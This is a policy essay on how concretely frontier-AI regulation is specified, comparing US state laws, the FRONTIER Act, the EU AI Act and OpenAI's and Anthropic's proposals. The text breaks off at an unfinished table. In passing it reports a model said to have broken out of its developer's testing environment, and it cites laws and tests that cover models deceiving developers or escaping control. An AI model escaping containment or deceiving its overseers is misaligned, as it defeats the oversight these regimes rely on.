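# Can government regulation of frontier AI developers be specified concretely?

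## What a regulator needs to have written down

In the autumn of 2026, many leaders of AI companies said governments could play a crucial role in supervising the technology's development. On 4 December, the Associated Press wrote in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that it was unclear what that supervision would look like in practice or how much oversight the companies would accept.

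A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is one of the few companies that train such models. Laws usually identify frontier models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train them. California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold at 10^26 operations and reserve their heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A business that builds its product on someone else's model is not a frontier developer, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

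### What gives a text its force

Whether a sentence binds a company depends on the kind of document it appears in. A statute is a law that a legislature has passed, and it binds the people it covers until the legislature changes it or a court strikes it down. An agency can adopt a rule only under a power that a statute gives it, and in the United States it normally publishes a draft and takes public comments first. A rule within that power binds as firmly as a statute. Guidance is an agency's advice on how to comply. Ignoring guidance does not itself break the law, but it may make it harder for a company to show that it met the underlying legal duty. A voluntary commitment is a promise that the company can withdraw.

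The accord that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed with President Trump in September 2026 is voluntary. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety. Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry.

The main attempts to override state AI laws over the past year have been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement. None of them is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast noted in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The December 2025 order told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state laws. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues that the president has no authority to eliminate those laws himself.

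A law can also make an existing document binding without changing its wording. Large developers were already publishing safety frameworks, which set out the risks they test for and the safeguards they apply, before any state required them. California's SB 53, which AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish such a framework and comply with it. This makes the company's own written promises legally binding. SB 53 can also give federal guidance legal force. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal guidance document on incident reporting, and a developer that chooses to follow the document but fails to meet its terms violates state law.

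### Eight questions

Somebody who wants to turn a call for oversight into a working regime has to answer eight questions.

1. Who is covered? A company should be able to work out the answer before it starts training, and an outsider should be able to check it. SB 53 lists both among the points that California's Department of Technology must weigh when it reviews the law's definitions.
2. Who oversees? The text has to name an office and settle whether that office can write rules or only receive documents.
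3. What standard applies? This is the level of danger, or the quality of safeguards, that separates lawful conduct from unlawful conduct.
4. What must developers report, to whom, and within how many hours or days?
5. Who inspects, who pays the inspector, and what may the inspector see?
6. Who can stop what? Halting a public release, the use of a model inside the company and a training run are different acts, and an official may have power over one and not the others.
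7. What are the penalties, and who can bring a case?
8. With what staff, and from what date? An office with no employees cannot read the reports it receives.

### Three degrees of answer

Answers to these questions can be more or less complete, and the least complete only state a duty. For example, the AI Kill Switch Act, a proposal that the law firm Crowell & Moring describes in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), would require companies to "[m]aintain a technical capability" to shut down their AI systems. An engineer cannot tell from those words alone whether cutting the power to a data centre would count, or whether the company has a minute or a day to shut a system down.

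A delegated duty is one that a named body must define by a set date. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and set 180-day deadlines for three rulemakings, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). One would set the minimum contents of a safety framework. A developer could not comply with that part on the day the bill passed, but it would know which official was responsible for the rule and when it was due.

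Some clauses appear to delegate a decision but omit either a deadline or the power to make it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* authorises an office in the Department of Financial Services to adopt rules "as needed", without setting a date. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update terms such as "frontier model", but the legislature would have to make any change.

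A duty is specific enough to follow if a compliance officer could carry it out tomorrow. SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident, which the statute defines, to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. The definition still leaves some room for judgement. It covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", and two companies could read the same logs and disagree about whether the risk had materially increased. Most statutes contain terms that require this kind of judgement, and companies still comply with them.

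A request can be precise without being legally binding. The National Law Review reported that House Democratic committee leaders have asked five frontier AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. That deadline is much shorter than California's, but no statute requires the companies to meet it.

Legislatures routinely leave detail to agencies, which can hire specialists and can change a rule faster than a legislature can amend a statute, so a gap in a bill is usually not proof that nobody knows how to fill it. That speed matters especially in AI. Doug Fiefia, a Utah state legislator, told a panel on 1 December that "Three years is a lifetime in AI", as Keith reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). He was objecting to a proposed three-year limit on state laws, but his remark applies equally to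 any number that a legislature fixes in a statute.

When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". By 27 March 2026 she had signed a replacement, which Davis Wright Tremaine describes as aligned with California's law. The missing detail was a drafting fault, and New York fixed it fairly easily, in about three months, largely by borrowing from California's law.

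The test does not address the hardest question, which is how dangerous a model may be. New York borrowed a scheme built on disclosure, in which each developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The think tank CSIS, in *Toward a Federal Framework*, sees signs of an emerging consensus on frontier regulation, but that consensus also centres on implementing and publishing safety frameworks and leaves the question open. An agency can choose between workable options in 180 days, but a deadline will not produce a measurement that nobody knows how to make. A careful drafter therefore also specifies what applies if the agency misses the deadline.

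### "Models should be tested before release"

Few people in the debate would object to this sentence, but no company could be fined for breaking it, because it doesn't specify which models it covers, which tests to run, who runs them or which results matter. The following is one workable version, and most of its parts come from existing texts.

1. This section applies to any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, later fine-tuning included, and whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.
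2. Such a developer must have each new or substantially modified frontier model tested before offering it to outside users or using it extensively inside the company.
3. The tests must measure whether the model can give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's control.
4. An outside tester with proven expertise must run the tests. Neither party may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
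5. The developer must give the tester the model, with and without its safeguards, and all the unredacted records the work reasonably requires. It may insist that the tester work on its premises.
6. The tester must sign a report on methods, results and conflicts of interest, and send it to the agency at least 30 days before the planned release or internal use.
7. If the report finds a capability above the agency's threshold, the developer may not proceed until it has the safeguards that the agency prescribes for that threshold. The agency must set thresholds and safeguards by rule within 180 days of enactment. Until it does, those in the developer's own safety framework apply.
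8. The attorney general may seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Covered developers pay the agency's costs in proportionate shares. The section takes effect on 1 January 2028.

Clause 1 uses the definitions that the three states share, and a company's finance department and training team could work out whether it is covered. Clause 2 is harder because a drafter has to choose between two approaches. SB 53 leaves each developer to explain in its framework when a model counts as "substantially modified", while the FRONTIER Act would have the Under Secretary write criteria.

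The words about internal use in clause 2 matter because SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a rule about deployment alone would miss a model that does damage while still inside the company. Representative Erin Houchin described such a case when the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. She said that an advanced system had just broken out of "its own developer's testing environment", in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Even clause 2 would not cover a model that escapes during testing. To cover that case, a drafter would have to move the duty earlier, into training, or attach conditions to the testing.

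The hazards in clause 3 come from the states' shared definition of catastrophic risk, which covers single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Clauses 4 to 6 adapt the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Illinois is the only one of the three states to require annual independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An audit checks whether a developer has done what the law and its own framework require, which an auditor can do from documents. Clause 5 goes further than the Illinois text because an evaluation tests what a model can do, and the tester needs the model itself for that. The 30-day period in clause 6 is a choice, and 20 or 45 days would be just as easy to follow.

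Clause 8 follows New York in its maximum penalties and in charging large developers for the cost of oversight. The start date is the one Illinois chose for its audits. The rule still doesn't name the agency, which would be easy to write down but politically difficult to agree on.

Clause 7 cannot be borrowed from the three state laws, because none of them sets a capability level above which a developer may not release a model. Each requires the developer to define its own thresholds and then follow its own framework. An agency could replace those with a common threshold, but only if tests exist that give similar results when different people run them. The fallback keeps the rule working in the meantime, but a developer with lenient thresholds would pass easily, and one with strict thresholds would have a reason to relax them.

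### Where the main instruments stand

Three of the five most developed texts are American state laws. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, he said that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling, according to the Springfield Business Journal. The closest federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, was introduced and referred to two House committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Outside the United States, the main text is the EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), under which the European Commission's AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose models.

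| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Statute, in effect since 1 January 2026 | Center Forward |
| New York RAISE Act | Statute, amended in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Davis Wright Tremaine |
| Illinois SB 315 | Statute; developers must file disclosure statements from 1 January 2027, and frameworks and audits follow from 1 January 2028 | Illinois General Assembly |
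| EU AI Act | Regulation in force since August 2024; duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, with Commission enforcement since August 2026 | Regulation 2024/1689 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bill, in committee | LegiScan |

A bill lapses if it has not passed when a Congress ends, so the FRONTIER Act will probably need to be reintroduced in January 2027, and its text may change by then. The July version would have barred states from adding their own duties in the areas it covers. On 19 November Trahan, one of the bill's two lead authors, released an outline that would let stronger state laws survive. Broadband Breakfast reported in *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) that she had not released the full text.

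The new Congress will be more favourable to such bills than the old one, but Democrats will not have enough votes to pass them alone. They won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, the minority's power to hold up a vote by prolonging debate, so a united Democratic caucus would still need four Republicans. President Trump keeps his veto until January 2029, and his administration has opposed binding safety mandates. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 and 67 votes if everyone votes, so many Republicans would have to vote against him. The National Law Review therefore expects AI bills either to win support from both parties or to be attached to legislation that Congress has to pass, such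 as the annual defence bill. It also says Democrats disagree among themselves, with proposals ranging from federal technical standards to a bank-style charter for AI firms. Trahan's rewrite has already put some of the bipartisan support at risk, because her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not endorsed the changes as of 1 December, according to the *Roundup*.

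## What AI companies' own documents say about regulation

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proposal for restraining their own industry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out five principles for a federal law. A few hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, called for limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. Google DeepMind also urged strict limits that day, as VandeHei and Allen noted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026).

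AI companies' documents vary in how specifically they define regulation. The most specific is a bill that Anthropic drafted in the autumn, which names a department, a court and the scale of disaster that would justify blocking a model. OpenAI's November post is the least specific. It names no regulator, and the common complaint that such documents never define how regulation would work is true of it.

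### Model constitutions

A model constitution is a document that sets out the values and behavior a company trains its AI model to have. Anthropic has one for its model Claude, and OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Both discuss oversight at length, but neither describes a regulator.

The documents discuss human oversight of models. In the January 2026 version of Claude's constitution, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human efforts to correct, retrain or shut it down. Anthropic gives its own official processes the final say on such matters because, it says, current laws and norms make it responsible for training and overseeing Claude. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the instructions a model may receive, with OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from businesses that build on the model, then those from users. Neither document sets up an outside body with authority over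 the company.

Neither text could do so, because each gives instructions to the model. Suppose Anthropic added a sentence telling Claude to answer a government inspector's questions truthfully. Claude might well comply if the training worked, but the inspector would still have no right to enter the building, see the training records or fine anyone, because only a legislature can grant those powers. Anthropic could also delete the sentence the next day.

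A legislature could still make a model's constitution binding, as California's SB 53 already does with large developers' safety frameworks. A company that trained its model to behave differently from the published text would then be breaking the law. That duty would come from the statute rather than the constitution, and someone would have to work out how to check a model's conduct against pages of general principles. A company's policy papers are a better source for its views on regulation than its constitution.

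### Three documents without a mechanism

In July 2026 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which called on governments to "pace" the development of frontier AI, meaning to slow it enough for safety measures to keep up. The letter left others to work out what a government would have to do. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues argue that pacing would require someone to specify the point at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. It would also require an incentive for companies past that point to move resources out of the riskiest research and into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

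Fist and colleagues are unsure whether pacing would do more good than harm, partly because a government might implement it badly. They still think some preparation is worthwhile, because their preferred version of pacing would be impossible without it. The steps they list include giving officials more visibility into automated research and building the government's ability to understand it. An open letter can reasonably leave such work to specialists, but a legislator would need more than the letter to know where to begin.

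The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement that six company heads signed in September, is a little more definite. It calls for auditors, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says it advocates something close to embedded examiners, outside inspectors who work inside a developer with continuing access. According to the Associated Press, it also left open the possibility of later regulation. But a bad audit would carry no legal consequence. Amodei welcomed the Accord but still wants legislation, because a single company that breaks its voluntary commitments could put the public at risk, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

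OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a 30 November post by Altman and Brockman, proposes two principles. One is that there should be limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, which can loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The other is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing a capability threshold. For the first threshold, the post proposes testing monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing.

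To locate the thresholds, OpenAI favours perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in a passage, one takes the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Over *N* tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p* ).

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would score 8, and a perfect predictor would score 1, so lower is better. The score depends on the passage and on how the model divides it into tokens. Two companies' figures are therefore comparable only if both companies use the same text and correct for differences in how their models divide it.

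OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. The published figures also come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. A regulator could not enforce a statute based on perplexity today.

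More importantly, the post doesn't give a value for the first threshold, say who would verify it, or specify a consequence for a company that crosses it without safeguards. It suggests common standards among developers and adds that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but it doesn't name a body that would make that decision. Altman acknowledged that the proposal was "a high-level idea" and that the details would matter a lot, in a message reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

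OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) was only a sketch, but it was more specific than the 2026 post about who would do the regulating. It proposed an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to cover any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. The document also suggested an agreed cap on how much AI capability could grow each year.

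### OpenAI's federal blueprint

Judging OpenAI on the November post alone would be unfair, because the company published a much longer paper, "Democratic Governance of Frontier AI", on 2 June 2026. Fatima Faisal Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, annotated OpenAI's paper provision by provision for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, to ask what the government would have to build for the plan to work.

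The blueprint has three parts. Congress would turn the common elements of the California, New York and Illinois laws into a national framework that overrides state laws on the same risks. It would strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the unit of the US Department of Commerce that evaluates AI models. The government would prepare the country for AI-related harm by working on computing infrastructure, biological defence and cybersecurity.

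Under this plan, large developers would have to evaluate their models for severe risks, publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and hire an independent auditor every year. CAISI would carry out a compulsory evaluation of each frontier model before release. But it could not block a release, and if it had not finished by a deadline, the developer could release the model.

That deadline makes the scheme's effectiveness depend on CAISI's capacity. If its staff could test only two models at once and three arrived together, the third developer could release its model without a completed evaluation and break no rule. Khan concludes that the requirement would be effective only if the agency had enough people and tools to keep pace with every frontier release.

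The blueprint leaves several important terms undefined. The most serious omission is "severe risk", because the duties to evaluate models, the whistleblower protections and the liability rules all depend on it. Khan also worries about "critical safety incident". She points to a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which after four years still has no settled definition of the incidents that companies must report.

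That comparison seems a little harsh, because SB 53 already defines the term and the blueprint proposes to build on that law. Congress could quickly copy the definition. Khan accepts that it could copy SB 53's definitions and penalties. Her stronger point is about what OpenAI would add to the state laws.

OpenAI wants developers and CAISI to track recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems develop their successors, and loss of control, in which a developer can no longer reliably direct or shut down a system. There is no agreed method for measuring either, and Khan finds that even cyber and weapons-related capabilities lack agreed evaluation methods. OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop the methods later, together with the companies whose models it would measure. Until then, a duty to monitor progress towards RSI cannot bind anyone, because no one could tell whether a company had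 met it.

Khan's most general finding is that the blueprint's duties depend on earlier steps that it leaves out. Someone must write a severe-risk evaluation before anyone can run it, comparable reports need a common format, and audits need certified auditors. OpenAI gives the most detail on the parts that Congress could enact quickly, above all the override of state laws. If Congress passed those parts first, it could override the state regimes before the federal one worked.

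Khan considers publishing safety frameworks and transparency reports the part most ready to implement, because templates already exist, but she still finds gaps. Under the proposal as written, a company would draft its own framework, write its own report and choose what to redact for security or trade secrets. The annual audit would check whether the company had followed its framework, but not whether the report was complete. A working version would need a list of required contents, a timetable, an office to receive the reports and someone to settle disputes over redactions. The regulator would also need a confidential, unredacted copy to compare with the public one.

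Each item on that list is an ordinary choice that a competent drafter could make this month. Khan also notices that the blueprint leaves out the public comment procedure by which an agency revises binding rules, but legislatures know how to write such clauses too. The missing tests for RSI and loss of control are more serious, because careful drafting cannot produce them.

Khan also questions OpenAI's assumption that the country needs a new private industry of assessors. There are only about five frontier developers, so she thinks a government team could probably do the work faster and more independently. She regards liability as the backstop for everything else, but it appears in the blueprint only as a single principle.

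### Anthropic's framework and its draft bill

Eight days after OpenAI published its blueprint, Anthropic released an "Advanced AI Framework" together with *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Until then Anthropic had mostly campaigned for transparency laws. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Laws that made companies disclose their tests and incidents, he argues, would supply evidence for better legislation later. He thinks the time for that legislation has come, because Anthropic's Mythos Preview model showed that frontier models pose real risks to cybersecurity.

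This is a respectable defence of vagueness in the earlier documents. It also means that readers can fairly expect more from the later ones.

The June proposal is modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party would test any AI model trained with more than a set amount of compute for four risks: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks in those areas, subject to safeguards against political favouritism. This power to block is the clearest difference from OpenAI's blueprint, under which the evaluator cannot block anything. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described Anthropic's ideas as going far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

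The proposal still left large choices open. Amodei wrote that either a government agency or a set of authorised private organisations could do the testing, and those would be very different systems. He did not define "unacceptable". Developers would report safety incidents "promptly", but he gave no deadline.

In the autumn Anthropic turned the framework into a draft federal bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. Politico obtained a copy in October. The full text was still not public on 23 October, according to Neely's *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (2026), so outsiders have had to rely on summaries. The most useful is *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts.

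Developers would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and a report on each new model, and report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce. Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer and would have 72 hours to report any "imminent enumerated risk" they found. The June framework, as Baker Botts describes it, limited the rules to companies that develop very large models and have either more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or an annual AI research budget of more than $1 billion.

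The bill also specifies when the government could block a model, which the blueprint does not. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Department of Commerce could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. Other federal agencies would lose any power to suspend the model.

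A government lawyer could work with this bill. Neely, who advises companies on AI governance, thinks its success will depend on less conspicuous details, such as the burden of proof and the meaning of "imminent". He also warns that a company drafting its own rules tends to choose requirements it can meet.

The difference between the June essay and the autumn draft is some evidence of that. The essay lists four risks that could justify a block. Baker Botts lists three in the draft, and the missing one is automated research, the activity Amodei now says most needs a speed limit. The standard also changed from "unacceptable risks" to an imminent catastrophe, which a judge would find easier to apply but a regulator could use far less often.

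### Amodei's five principles

Amodei returned to the subject in September with an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed three steps: companies would admit embedded examiners, democratic governments and industry would coordinate on the pace of development, and the United States would seek agreement with other governments, including China. Legislation was not his focus at that point. He wrote that passing laws takes time, so companies should agree on standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

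The November sequel, addressed to legislators, sets out five principles for companies whose models are at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes the principles in full.

1. A developer must assess a model's risks before releasing it, and also when it starts training a new frontier model or starts using one internally. It must make serious incidents public.
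2. A government agency, or a third party that the government has authorised, must test and audit. Officials may block a model's release, training or internal use if it poses an unacceptable risk to society, under a clear procedure.
3. Independent evaluators must have access close to that of an employee.
4. After a large advance in capability, a developer must wait about 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve its successor. The agency may extend the wait.
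5. A model that reaches a given level of capability must meet safety and security standards to match. If it does not, officials may block its training or deployment.

The list covers conduct inside the company and would give officials power over training, internal use and release. Amodei calls it "an early outline", and it does not name the agency, quantify the standards in the fifth principle or set a deadline for reporting incidents.

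The fourth principle comes closest to a rule a company could follow, because it contains a number, but someone would still have to decide which advances are large enough to trigger it. According to Diario TI, Amodei has welcomed OpenAI's publication of its perplexity figures as a step towards a common measure of capability, though the weaknesses Pachocki admitted would matter here too.

Anthropic has begun to apply parts of the outline to itself. It moved the start of its next model's main training run from November to January, and it plans to try a 14-day waiting period. InfoCom pointed out that this is much shorter than the period Amodei wants in law. A company that waits alone falls behind competitors that don't, which makes the shorter period understandable and is also a reason to want a law that applies to everyone.

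The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the first principle and asks who would audit the risk assessments, and who would decide what they must contain and whether they are good enough. A drafter would have to answer these questions next. Thezvi doubts that anyone can specify such a report tightly enough to stop an unwilling company from gaming it. He cites Anthropic, which wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 while keeping a separate safety policy. If he is right, a law that makes companies follow their published promises may only lead them to publish more cautious ones.

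Amodei is firm enough on two points for a drafter to use them. He says federal law should mainly set minimum standards, which states may exceed in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care.

### Does Anthropic support what Amodei describes?

Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the legal research group LawAI, called the November essay very good but argued that people should judge Anthropic by its lobbying. He wrote that the company had supported "exactly one federal bill", meaning its own autumn draft, and that this bill attempted none of the sensible things in the essay. He thinks Anthropic's record is that of a company that wants to race towards recursive self-improvement with as little democratic oversight as possible. Common Dreams (2026) printed his post in full.

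The Baker Botts summary supports much of the criticism. Amodei wants officials to be able to halt training and internal use when a model poses an unacceptable risk or falls short of the safety standards for its capability, but the draft would let them act only against an imminent disaster, and only through a court. Amodei also wants states to be free to go further in most areas, but the draft would override some of their laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The summary mentions neither embedded examiners nor a waiting period before a new model helps build the next one.

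Bullock's claim that the draft attempts none of what the essay describes is too strong. The draft includes compulsory testing, outside evaluation and incident reports, which overlap with the first two principles. Anthropic has also backed state legislation, and Amodei wrote in June that the company had helped to pass the California, New York and Illinois laws. Those laws mostly require disclosure, so Anthropic's support for them doesn't show that it would accept a regulator with strong powers to stop a model.

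In October, before Bullock wrote, an Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft, saying it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). This statement does not explain why the draft is narrower than the essays. Bullock thinks Anthropic's official position is that the bill was a mistake, and he finds that implausible.

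Amodei wrote that he intends to make it one of his top priorities to advocate for "as much of items 1-5 as possible", ideally in federal law and with states largely free to adopt stronger protections. In reply, Bullock proposes writing a strong bill on those lines and asking Anthropic to support or oppose it in public. He predicts that the company will oppose it but says he would love to be wrong. Such a bill seems the right test of Amodei's promise, because the company could have changed its mind in the six weeks between the leak of the draft and the essay, and only its response to an actual bill will show whether it did.

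Other critics reject the approach itself. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, also quoted by Common Dreams, argue that regulating models case by case will fail because nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model will become. They fear that companies would carry on as before, but with official approval. Because their objection is about whether the regime would work, it would apply equally to a bill that specified every detail.

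### How the documents compare

The table scores each policy document against the eight questions a working regime has to answer. "Specific" means a company or an official could act on the answer as written. "Partial" means the document answers part of the question and leaves the rest to an agency or a later text. "Principle" means the document states an aim but no rule. A dash means neither the document nor the accounts of it discussed above give an answer.

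| Question | Employees' letter | White House Accord | Altman and Brockman post | OpenAI blueprint | Anthropic framework | Anthropic draft bill | Amodei's five principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | – | Specific | Principle | Principle | Specific | Specific, if it keeps the framework's test | Principle |
| Who oversees? | Principle | – | – | Specific | Partial | Specific | Principle |
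| What standard applies? | – | – | Principle | Partial | Principle | Specific for blocking | Principle |
| What must developers report? | – | – | – | Partial | Principle | Partial | Partial |
| Who inspects? | – | Partial | – | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Who can stop what? | – | – | – | Specific: CAISI cannot block | Partial | Specific | Partial |
| What are the penalties? | – | – | – | Principle | – | – | Principle |
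| What staff, and from what date? | – | – | – | Principle | – | – | – |

The complaint that company documents leave regulation undefined is true of the employees' letter and the post by Altman and Brockman. It is also true of the Accord, apart from the list of signatories and the call for auditors. It is only half true of OpenAI's blueprint, which names an agency and gives it a compulsory task but relies on tests that do not exist. Amodei's principles describe a set of powers clearly but leave others to choose the agency and the thresholds. Common Dreams, which is not sympathetic to AI companies, considers them more detailed than the proposals from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. Google's best-known idea is a self-regulatory body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers, which DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed in the summer, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down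 Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026).

The complaint is wrong about Anthropic's draft bill on the central question of who may stop a model and on what grounds. The draft shows that a company can write a concrete regulatory clause when it wants to. But its most exact wording limits the government to one department, one court and a very high threshold. Similarly, Khan found that OpenAI was most precise about overriding state laws. A legislator who borrows from either company will find the limits on government power largely written, but will have to add most of the provisions for fines, staff and measuring danger.

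## Which developers and models are covered

Legislators can define which companies a law covers by any of five criteria: training compute, revenue, research spending, measured capability, or designation by an agency. They care about capability, but it is an awkward criterion because nobody can measure a model before it exists. A company would learn whether the law applied only after paying for the training run. A duty to test models also can't sensibly depend on the results of those tests. Compute is a rough substitute for capability, but a developer can estimate it in advance from its own plans.

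Revenue and research spending describe the company rather than the model. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, argues for building regulation around the large companies that develop the most powerful models, because criteria based on a model's characteristics may quickly go out of date. American regulators often take this company-based approach in finance and insurance. Under designation, an official names a particular model or company. Designation can cover a dangerous model that falls below every numerical threshold, but companies cannot easily predict when it will be used.

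The federal government's voluntary testing framework shows the problem with having no numerical threshold. It reportedly covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. A person familiar with a briefing on it said that neither term was clearly defined, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). Companies can tolerate that vagueness while the framework is voluntary, but if violations carried fines, the first dispute would be over whether the law applied.

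### The thresholds in each text

Every binding law or proposal in the table below starts with a compute test, and all except the EU AI Act add a financial test. The entry for Anthropic comes from its "Advanced AI Framework", published in June (Anthropic, 2026).

| Text | Training compute | Financial test | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, for the heavier duties | AGORA |
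| New York RAISE Act | Same | Same | New York State Senate |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same | Same | Illinois General Assembly |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" developer | More than 10^26 operations | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in the past 36 months | Office of Rep. Lori Trahan |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" developer | Same | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in the past 36 months | Office of Rep. Lori Trahan |
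| Anthropic's framework | More than 10^25 operations | Over $500 million a year in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year in AI research spending | Anthropic |
| EU AI Act, presumption of systemic risk | More than 10^25 operations | None | Regulation 2024/1689 |

The three states count revenue from all of a company's lines of business and from its affiliates. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the Illinois thresholds as materially identical to those in the other two states. The test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, which makes it easy to check but creates a delay. A company with revenue of $400 million in 2026 would not face the heavier duties at any point in 2027, even if its revenue reached $5 billion by that summer. The FRONTIER Act avoids most of this delay by recalculating the totals on the first day of every month.

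New York's RAISE Act originally had a cost test too, covering only models whose training compute cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but the final version follows California's definition. A fixed cost test would have excluded more models as computing became cheaper. Without one, cheaper computing brings more developers under the basic duties, though the revenue test exempts the smaller ones from the other duties.

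The EU's threshold works differently from the American ones. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the legal test is whether a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model above 10^25 operations has them, but the provider can try to rebut this. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* explains that the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold case by case, based on their capabilities.

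The next table uses three invented companies to show how much the choice of test matters. The first is a research laboratory that relies on investors' money, the second is a retail group that has trained a large model for its own shops and website, and the third is a specialist AI company with an efficient model. The EU column assumes that each company puts its model on the European market.

| Company | State laws | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework | EU AI Act |
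|---|---|---|---|---|
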